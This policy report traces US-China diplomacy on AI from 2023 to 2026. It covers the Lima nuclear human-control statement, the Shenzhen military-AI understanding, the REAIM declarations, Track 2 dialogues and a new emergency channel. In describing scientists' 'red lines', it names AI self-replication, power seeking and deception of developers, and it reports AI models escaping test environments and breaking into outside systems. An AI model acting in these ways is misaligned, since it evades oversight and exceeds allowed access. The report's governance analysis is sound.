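Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time in Trump's second term. AI came up only briefly. According to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi saw "good potential" for working together on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases, and said the responsible departments should talk more. He did not mention Geneva, a second round of talks or the risks of AI, and Trump's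 reported remarks did not mention AI.

The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), does not mention AI. It covers tariffs, soybeans, chemicals used to make fentanyl, and Chinese controls on rare earths (metals that electronics makers need). Fudan's scholars write that both sides at Busan expressed a commitment to cooperating on AI, but the Chinese readout attributes the idea to Xi alone.

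According to Fortune (2025), Trump said after the Busan meeting that the presidents had discussed sales to China of computer chips, on which AI runs, and that the Chinese would speak to Nvidia, the American chip designer, about buying some. The United States also agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of companies already on its lists. The two sides thus took up the Chinese complaint from Geneva as part of a trade bargain, but did not discuss the American complaint or AI safety.

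### Failure or first contact

Americans who took part in the talks, or who have since advised on how to run the next ones, mostly describe Geneva as a failure. The four participants blame Chinese conduct. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the makeup of the delegations and want both sides to send senior officials and technical specialists next time. They also want chip controls kept off the agenda. The Asia Society focuses less on blame and argues that leaders can open a channel by endorsing it, but that it will last only if agencies on both sides have the expertise and authority to follow up.

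More favorable views of the talks were common at the time. Harjani thought it a good sign that the two sides had met at all, given the tension between them, and saw the meeting as a precedent for later talks. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reported experts' view that the meeting had created a platform for each country to learn from the other's rules.

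Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the Geneva talks produced no significant results but calls holding them "an important step". He adds that the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work, though neither readout lists any. Sullivan oversaw the policy, so he has some interest in judging it generously.

Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, gave another reason for such talks at an event covered by Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. She said they let Washington see where Chinese AI is going and what its weaknesses are. This is a good argument for meeting regularly, since the single day in Geneva, much of it apparently spent on chip controls, cannot have revealed much.

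Both camps accept that the day produced nothing concrete, but they disagree about whether it made anything later easier. The best candidate is the statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima six months afterwards. The newsletter AI Safety in China credits the Geneva dialogue with producing it. But Sullivan says the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it must have begun around the time of Woodside or earlier. The Geneva meeting may still have helped it along.

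Little carried over from Geneva to the 2026 talks. Center's post at the State Department no longer existed, and trade negotiators had taken over the subject from the diplomats. Beijing may also have changed its mind about whom to send. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China was still working out which ministries should attend, and that it wanted technical rather than political talks.

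## Human control of nuclear weapons and other military decisions

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, at an Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, Peru. They agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first such statement, and their presidents have made no written agreement about AI and weapons since.

### The wording in Lima

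The two governments issued separate texts, but both word the commitment identically, as "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders "affirmed" this need in the White House text and "stressed" it in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024).

The sentence does not mention AI, but both governments placed it in a paragraph about AI, and Sullivan told reporters in Lima that it concerned "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine" (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Taken literally, it would rule out a launch system run by a simple timer as well as one run by a neural network.

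The American readout also has a sentence about military AI in general, which the leaders thought their countries should develop "in a prudent and responsible manner" after weighing the risks. China's first readout does not include this point or the presidents' agreement to deal with the risks of AI systems. Both appear in a longer account by the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which the ministry published less than four hours later.

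### How officials reached it

Before the 2023 Woodside summit, the Americans had hoped to bar AI from the systems that command and control nuclear weapons. They did not get a ban, or even formal talks about one. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep discussing the issue with Wang Yi, according to a New York Times report quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. *Too Much Too Soon* judged the American aim too ambitious, since the two countries seemed to have had few direct conversations about military AI.

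Officials briefly resumed talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, but these stalled (Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*). In July 2024 China cancelled a meeting of the arms control working group to protest an American arms sale to Taiwan (heise online's *USA and China*). It had also broken off talks over Taiwan in August 2022. In the summer of 2024 Chhabra, who had led the American team in Geneva, said that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that every country should sign up to this. By then the White House had disclosed that China refused to do so (GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*). In September, at a summit in Seoul, China did not endorse a text containing a similar promise.

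Sullivan later gave two reasons for the difficulty. Chinese officials are habitually sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so an agreement with the United States would have exposed a difference between China and Russia.

It is not clear what changed Beijing's mind between September and November. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan, he declined to speak for the Chinese. The Lima sentence was narrower than the Seoul text, and China could agree to it as one of two great powers rather than as one signatory among dozens. The timing may also have helped, because Biden had two months left in office and could not follow up with demands for more.

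The Geneva talks probably deserve little of the credit. Asia Financial, drawing on Reuters, reported that the talks were not believed to have covered nuclear decisions. The conversations between Sullivan and Wang more likely deserve it, along with the urging of American experts.

### What the sentence leaves open

A decision to launch nuclear weapons depends on a lot of machinery, which specialists call nuclear command and control. A simplified version runs like this:

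1. Satellites and radars pick up what may be an attack, and software helps judge whether it is real.
2. Officers prepare options for the country's leader, with targets for each.
3. The leader decides.
4. The order travels to the crews, who launch the missiles.

The Lima sentence covers the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not limit the use of AI in early warning, choosing targets, advising the leader or passing on the order.

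The Lima statement does not define "human control", so it does not require that a leader have enough time to decide, or any information that did not come from an AI system. Suppose an AI warning system mistakes a harmless signal for incoming missiles, another program recommends an immediate strike on particular targets, and a president with a few minutes to choose accepts the recommendation. Because a human made the decision, both governments could say that they had kept to the statement, even though a software error had caused the war.

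American policy already went further than this. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Seoul text similarly called for human control and involvement "for all actions" of this kind, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). In Lima, Washington accepted weaker wording than its own to get Beijing's agreement.

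Some accounts make the statement sound stronger than it is. GZERO Media's headline, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, suggests that China renounced AI in its nuclear forces. McGuire correctly describes the agreement as being about who makes the decision, but then calls nuclear weapons the one capability for which the two countries would give up "the advantages of integrating AI". Neither readout commits the two countries to that. In 2023 the Americans had sought an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but failed to get one.

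On conventional forces, the Lima texts contain only the sentence about prudence and responsibility, which does not specify any weapon or practice that either country would have to avoid.

### Why both sides could agree

The statement was possible mainly because neither government had to change what it was doing. The United States had already committed itself to human control, and in October 2024, a month before Lima, the Biden administration covered nuclear launch in a national security memorandum on AI. There is less evidence about China's position. Experts told GZERO Media that China had signalled at the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided direct official statements. Still, China's leaders insist on the Communist Party's command of the army, so they seem unlikely to let a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

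MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that the two countries negotiated only when and in what setting to announce the policy. Neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Specialists call this parallel action, in which each side takes a safety step for its own reasons, without a bargain, and tells the other. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest it as a model for any understandings that come out of the new AI dialogue.

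The promise took more than a year to negotiate, probably because it had diplomatic drawbacks for Beijing. Besides the awkwardness with Moscow, it could set a precedent for further concessions. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions to Washington helped bring about the Soviet Union's decline. A government that thinks this way will hesitate to make even a harmless promise if it expects pressure to make a riskier one later. Sullivan did present the promise as a beginning, telling reporters in Lima that "you need to start somewhere" and that the two countries were now building a foundation for reducing nuclear risks together.

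He also said there was no imminent danger of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. The risk he described was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. On that view, the statement was useful mostly as practice in negotiating. He said the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance that it would carry the agreement forward.

### Why nobody can check it

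As Kissinger and Allison had argued, inspectors can count warheads much more easily than they can observe AI. Sullivan adds that working out everything a given algorithm can do is even harder.

Limits on launch authority may be the hardest to verify. An arsenal could have the same missiles, silos and submarines whether a president or a computer controlled it. The difference would lie in software and standing orders, held on networks that are among each government's most closely guarded. Even an inspector with full access would learn only what was installed that day, because engineers could change the software afterward. An inspector would also have difficulty telling whether an officer weighs a machine's advice or always approves it. The other side might learn of a violation only after a launch.

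McGuire thinks that any agreement limiting AI would be impossible to verify and that China would probably not keep to it. These problems matter less for the Lima statement than for a treaty limiting weapons, because if neither country wants to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons, neither gains by cheating.

A country's reasons for keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons can change. One that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has some reason to make retaliation automatic. China has more reason to fear this than the United States because its arsenal is smaller. American estimates cited by Asia Financial put China's operational warheads at 500 in 2023 and the United States' at 1,770. The Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030 and to hold many of them at higher readiness. Missiles that can be launched faster let leaders fire before an attack lands, which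 makes fast warning more important. A government under that pressure would probably automate warning and advice, which the Lima statement allows, before automating the decision itself.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Two years later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, where they also discussed trade and nuclear weapons. The next day Bessent, a member of Trump's cabinet, announced a broader agreement, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's name for AI). He added that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

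Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. A ship's defences may fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The two navies would have to change this if humans must take part in "any" military decision, but not if the rule covers only "major" actions. Later in the interview he used the narrower version, saying that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

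"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the Lima statement. An officer who launches a swarm of drones and then watches them choose their targets has been involved, but has not controlled that choice. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Trump's account was less specific. He spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions (HuffPost Greece, citing Reuters).

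The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The remark is about AI as a whole, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's own, not as something the two presidents agreed. He had said much the same at the White House in September, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). Bessent had used similarly general language on 10 November, when he said that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as ChinaTechNews.com reported.

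The presidents may have discussed armed forces and Xinhua may have left it out, as the Foreign Ministry at first left military AI out of its Lima readout in 2024. But the ministry added the missing sentence the same day, whereas the Shenzhen understanding was still not in any written statement from the talks when VOA reported on it the following week. Or Xi may have repeated his usual line about human control, and Bessent may have presented it as a military commitment. Public information does not settle which happened, but an agreement that one side has described on television and the other has not described at all is weaker than the one in Lima.

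Both militaries are putting more AI into their forces. On 30 September, Frudd reported, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand American use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. Liao worries that, without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A rule requiring only that a human be "involved" would not prevent this.

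Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, McGuire called nuclear weapons "a class of one" and predicted that neither country would accept limits on AI in any other part of its forces. That prediction still holds if the Shenzhen understanding requires as little as Bessent's narrower wording implies, because neither country would have given up anything.

### Declarations by many countries

The two governments have also had chances to sign broader texts, mainly at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began in The Hague in February 2023 with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the first summit, according to the Dutch government's *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). None of the three summit texts is legally binding.

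| Summit | Text | Countries endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

China endorsed the 2023 text twelve days after an American fighter shot down its balloon, while its defence minister was refusing to take Austin's call. The text was easy to accept. Its 25 points include a pledge that "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI in the military domain", according to Courthouse News. A country could keep this pledge and still let a machine choose targets, as long as somebody answered for the result. Human rights experts complained that the text did not address AI-guided drones or the risk of AI escalating a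 conflict (Sterling, 2023, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*).

The Seoul text was more detailed. Besides the nuclear passage, it called for stopping terrorists and others from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. China took part in the summit but did not sign. Two months later it accepted the narrower nuclear sentence in Lima, so it probably objected to the breadth of the Seoul text, or to the forum, rather than to human control of a nuclear launch.

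At the third REAIM summit, the United States joined China in declining to endorse the final text. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its 20 principles on the day, one of which affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons (Dawn). Spain's Foreign Ministry later listed 45 signatories (*A Coruña Declaration*, 2026). RSIS (2026) noted that it was the first REAIM text without the support of either power, and doubted whether there would be a fourth summit. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but fear accepting them while their adversaries do not. Nine months after the summit, Bessent reported that the US and Chinese presidents had privately agreed on something close to the principle of human responsibility.

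At the 2023 summit the United States put forward its own framework on military AI, while China recommended working through the United Nations (Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*). The American text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, is a list of voluntary practices. Under it, militaries should review AI weapons for legality, test them throughout their working lives, use them within a responsible human chain of command, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The first version also contained the broad American wording on nuclear weapons, but the State Department removed that passage from the version it reissued in November 2023, shortly before Woodside. More than fifty countries have endorsed the declaration, but China has not.

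### China's own papers

Beijing had set out its views before the first of these summits. In a December 2021 position paper for UN talks on conventional weapons, it asked countries, especially the major ones, to develop military AI prudently and responsibly and not to seek absolute military advantage through it. The phrase "prudent and responsible" appears again in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and in the Lima sentence on military AI. The Lima paragraph thus seems to combine a sentence Washington wanted with one in Beijing's language.

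The request to forgo absolute advantage is aimed fairly clearly at the United States, which Bessent says "must stay ahead" in AI. It also partly explains why the two governments differ. The American declaration covers how a military should run its AI systems, while the Chinese paper also covers how much of a lead any one country should have.

An earlier Chinese paper, from 2018, lists the features of the lethal autonomous weapons that the UN talks should be concerned with. Such a weapon kills, carries out its whole task without human intervention, cannot be stopped once it has started, strikes indiscriminately, and teaches itself abilities beyond what its makers expected. Few armies would want one like that, and a drone that finds and attacks its own targets but has an off switch would not meet the definition. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as reissued in January 2023, requires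 "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not forbid weapons that select their own targets. If each government interprets the Shenzhen understanding according to its own document, both could keep to it without withdrawing any weapons.

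## Unofficial talks between scientists, scholars and former officials

In April 2024, a group of American and Chinese experts announced that they agreed people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two of the Americans, Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl, reported this in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The group was a Track 2 dialogue, meaning that nobody in it spoke for a government. Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in Lima seven months later.

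Several unofficial dialogues have covered AI since 2019, and the longest-running one kept meeting during the two years when officials did not. Their effect on what the governments agreed is much harder to show.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy hosted a peace forum with a session on AI. People from Brookings then asked the centre's head, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. Her deputy, Xiao Qian, gave this account in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event. The first round of the dialogue took place in October 2019.

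Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue for Brookings, recalled that people in both capitals were talking about an arms race while the two sides had little contact on the subject. He also thought rules for military AI might begin between the US and China and later reach other countries, because in his reading the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers and spread the same way.

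The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest pay for the dialogue, so neither government can end it by cutting funding, though Beijing could presumably keep the Chinese team at home. The teams meet in neutral countries, and met online during the pandemic. Kahl, who leads the Americans, was undersecretary of defense for policy under Biden. Xiao draws on a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, not all of whom attend every meeting.

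For the first few years the teams published nothing, but each side circulated memos before the meetings. Meserole thought the most useful were those on how AI systems fail. If each country believes the other is ignoring the flaws in its military AI, he argued, each has a reason to skip its own safeguards and hurry. A memo showing that the other side knows about the flaws weakens that reason.

The teams also play war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident, and designed them so that nobody could tell which country the weapon belonged to. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. Schneider also learned what each team feared most from the accidents it proposed.

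Their best-known product is a pair of glossaries, both published in August 2024. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains only the American experts' definitions and warns that none of them is official. The Chinese experts published their own, although Forrest called the product a "common glossary". At a round in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 more terms, all concerning risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

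The Chinese and American definitions differ from the first term, "weapon". Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) divides weapons into offensive and defensive ones, and the American entry does not. Dong Ting, who worked on the Chinese text, said at the Brookings event in January 2025 that the purpose was "understanding why we define things differently", China Daily reported.

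The American entry on "meaningful human control" covers ground that the Lima statement left open. It has three parts:

- The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that the action is lawful.
- The weapon's makers have designed and tested it for effective control, and the operators have proper training.

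A president who approves a machine's recommendation within minutes, with no information except the machine's output, would probably fail the first two. The presidents did not adopt a test of this kind.

### From the experts to the Lima statement

R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue, described in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) how such talks are meant to inform governments. Officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every question, so outsiders work through the possibilities. Governments can then take up an idea or reject it with "total deniability". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as a main conduit for policy ideas in China, where many of them advise senior leaders.

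Participants like to cite the Lima statement as an example of the talks' influence. In April 2024 Hass and Kahl wrote that both teams agreed humans must keep control of "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". In November the presidents affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The following January, Kahl said the group was proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle. Forrest, who funds the work, went further and credited the glossary with the progress on nuclear weapons.

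The timing and wording are consistent with the experts having influenced the sentence. However, human control had been written American policy since 2022, and by Sullivan's account the two governments took more than a year to negotiate the sentence, so they had started before Hass and Kahl published theirs. Washington therefore did not need the experts to persuade it. If they made a difference, it was probably in Beijing, where people such as Fu Ying could have assured officials that the Americans meant what they said, or that the promise would require China to give up little. This is plausible, but the public evidence for it amounts to a sequence of dates, and talks designed to be deniable rarely leave stronger evidence.

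The Geneva talks are evidence against this. Weeks before the talks, Hass and Kahl suggested subjects to the two governments, including accidental military escalation, cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids, help making dangerous pathogens, and deepfake videos. The two teams had by then met nine times. The officials still arrived with different ideas of what the meeting was for, and Hass later called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared".

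Chinese writers tend to give these talks more credit. A 2024 article on China-US Focus said Track 2 talks had laid "an important foundation" for the official dialogue, but did not trace any particular idea from the unofficial talks to the official ones. Much of the favourable evidence also comes from people with a stake in the talks. Siddiqui and colleagues present scientists' talks as a complement to official diplomacy, and Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum, which hosts the best known of them.

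### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior computer scientists from China and the West. They focus more on AI systems that escape control or help people do enormous harm than on military uses of AI. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is one of the main conveners. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the same award, regularly signs their statements.

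At the first meeting, in Britain in October 2023, the scientists asked the leading AI companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also recommended "red lines" that no AI system may cross, and wanted any system that crossed one shut down at once along with all its copies, according to statements that Wasil and Durgin collected. They did not yet list the lines.

They did so in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The signatories included Yao, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* rules out five things, and the scientists described the list as incomplete:

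- **Replication or improvement:** an AI system copying or improving itself, or building others as able as itself, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- **Power seeking:** acting to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Weapons:** substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks:** carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own.
- **Deception:** misleading its makers or regulators about what it can or might do.

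These lines are less strict than they look. The first does not stop a company from ordering its AI to help build a better one, because the order counts as explicit approval. Somebody would have to decide how much is too much under "unduly" and "substantially", and a government that wanted to enforce the list would have to write most of the rules itself.

At the third IDAIS meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the group proposed international agreements on emergencies, a system of safety guarantees for advanced AI, and more research on verification, so that outsiders could check what developers or states claim, according to IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that national safety authorities would have developers register their models and make certain disclosures. Under the statement,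 published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own government that a system will not cross the red lines. Countries could deny market access to anyone who failed to comply.

The scientists handed this statement to policymakers who joined them on the second day. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025 and discussed AI systems that deceive people or pursue aims their makers did not intend, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

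The phrase "red lines" has since spread. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to put such lines in force by the end of 2026, though they did not specify any. Transformer reported that many of the Beijing signatories were among them, and doubted that much would follow while the American government was opposed (*Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*). In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named red lines as one of four priorities for governing AI, IISD reported. That October about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, after AI models had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), drawing on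 Reuters).

### Company staff in Geneva, 2023

Companies that build AI systems have also joined unofficial talks. Scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in early 2024, and Il Sole 24 Ore summarised the FT's report in *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The participants discussed the risks of AI and how to encourage investment in safety research. A negotiator said the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand.

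The Shaikh Group, which usually mediates in conflict regions, organised the talks. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions, so the Italian headline is misleading. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's largest technology companies, did not take part, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. One participant told the Financial Times that there could be no international safety standards "without an agreement between this group of actors". The large Chinese companies, none of which took part, would have had to carry out such an agreement.

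In September 2024 the Chinese companies Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu announced work with Microsoft, Google and Meta on security standards for language models, covering problems such as data leaks and tampering, through a Geneva-based academy (GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*). Such standards protect each company's own products, so competitors can agree on them fairly easily.

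Relations between the leading American developers and their Chinese rivals have since become more hostile. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to stop Chinese companies from extracting their models' abilities. The forum's executive director as of January 2025 was Meserole, who had helped found the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

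### A Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Other countries followed, and the institutes formed an international network without China. It was unclear which Chinese group they would have invited, since several wanted the role of national institute in 2024 and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

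In February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris, Chinese institutions unveiled a body of their own, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues think this arrangement let the government avoid favoring one of them.

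CnAISDA differs from its counterparts mainly in capacity. The British institute started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA had no separate staff, research teams or budget, and that its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Its website was only in English, which fits its main job of talking to foreigners. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

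The association's standing with the Chinese government is uncertain, though an official of the state planning commission has publicly confirmed government backing, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. In July 2026 it gathered more than 70 participants, including visitors from the United States and Britain, in Shanghai for a closed-door discussion of testing and standards. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes the association as "representing China". The test methods presented at the meeting came from the association's members, such as Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory.

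An American official who wants to compare tests of advanced models therefore has a Chinese body to write to, but its member institutions run the tests. The Shanghai laboratory has used the British institute's software. The ministries and the internet regulator, not this body, have authority over Chinese companies. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named. The same department houses the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The listing does not forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage researchers who are unsure what is allowed.

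### Objections to Track 2

The same few people take part in many of these talks. Yao signed the first three IDAIS statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and is a leader of CnAISDA. Fu Ying helped found the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and speaks for CnAISDA. Participants say this familiarity is useful, and Meserole says friendships made in person kept his dialogue going through the pandemic. A more serious problem is that most scientists who attend meetings about catastrophe already fear one, so their agreement is little evidence of their governments' views. Yao and other Chinese scientists signed the red lines in March 2024, but in Geneva two months later, by American accounts, Chinese officials treated the loss of control over AI as an academic question.

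The Chinese participants are also less independent than most American scholars. University presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, and research priorities follow national goals. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Xiao asks Washington for "a shift in mindset" about AI rivalry and makes no matching request of Beijing. But scholars need ties to the leadership to carry messages to it. Chinese experts also disagree with one another. At the January 2025 event, Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead to human-level general AI, while Xiao described "a very fierce debate" in China on the question.

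These talks decide nothing, as critics object and most participants concede. Kyle Chan of Brookings argued in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that official talks matter because they give Chinese institutions a "green light from the top". Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao calls Track 2 a "supplementary channel". Track 2 is also vulnerable to politics. Xiao said that new sanctions made the meetings harder and that progress had been limited. Hass answers that progress is "jagged", with many fruitless meetings and then a sudden advance. He may be right, but the same argument could be used to excuse almost any number of fruitless meetings.

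The unofficial talks continued while the official dialogue on AI was not meeting. The teams held their twelfth round in Munich in February 2025, less than a month after Trump took office, and had held fourteen by June 2026. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos for the official dialogue to resume, according to AI Safety in China. When the presidents agreed in May to revive it, each country had experts who had spent more than six years learning what the other side meant by its terms.

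## The 2026 dialogue and the channel for AI incidents

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited access to it. Trump was due in Beijing the following month. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thinks Mythos was at least part of the reason AI gained momentum as a topic in the days before the visit.

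According to Lee, Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, or a pretext for keeping China away from the best models. Then they began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and logistics exposed. This worry was more practical than the fear of runaway AI discussed in Geneva, but it was mostly about how Americans might use a model, not about a model acting on its own.

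Mythos probably explains the timing of the talks better than it explains why the Americans were willing to hold them. In 2025, Trump's officials showed little interest in Biden's dialogue. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### From Beijing to Washington

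Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The main new bodies created were a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, through which the two governments would manage commerce. The agreement on AI became public four days later, when a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, about it. Guo said the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, Xinhua reported, but he gave no date and named no lead agency. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) nevertheless thought the meeting had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework".

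Four months passed before officials met. On 7 September an AFP reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry to confirm that talks would take place in mid-September. Mao Ning, the spokeswoman, said only that the two sides were keeping in touch about AI, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV.

The talks took place that month in New York, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Bessent and He Lifeng chaired the AI session themselves, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. They agreed to create a channel for major AI emergencies and to hold another round before the end of the year.

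China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. In 2024 the Chinese readout called the Geneva talks the "first meeting" of a government dialogue. Neither dialogue has had a confirmed second meeting.

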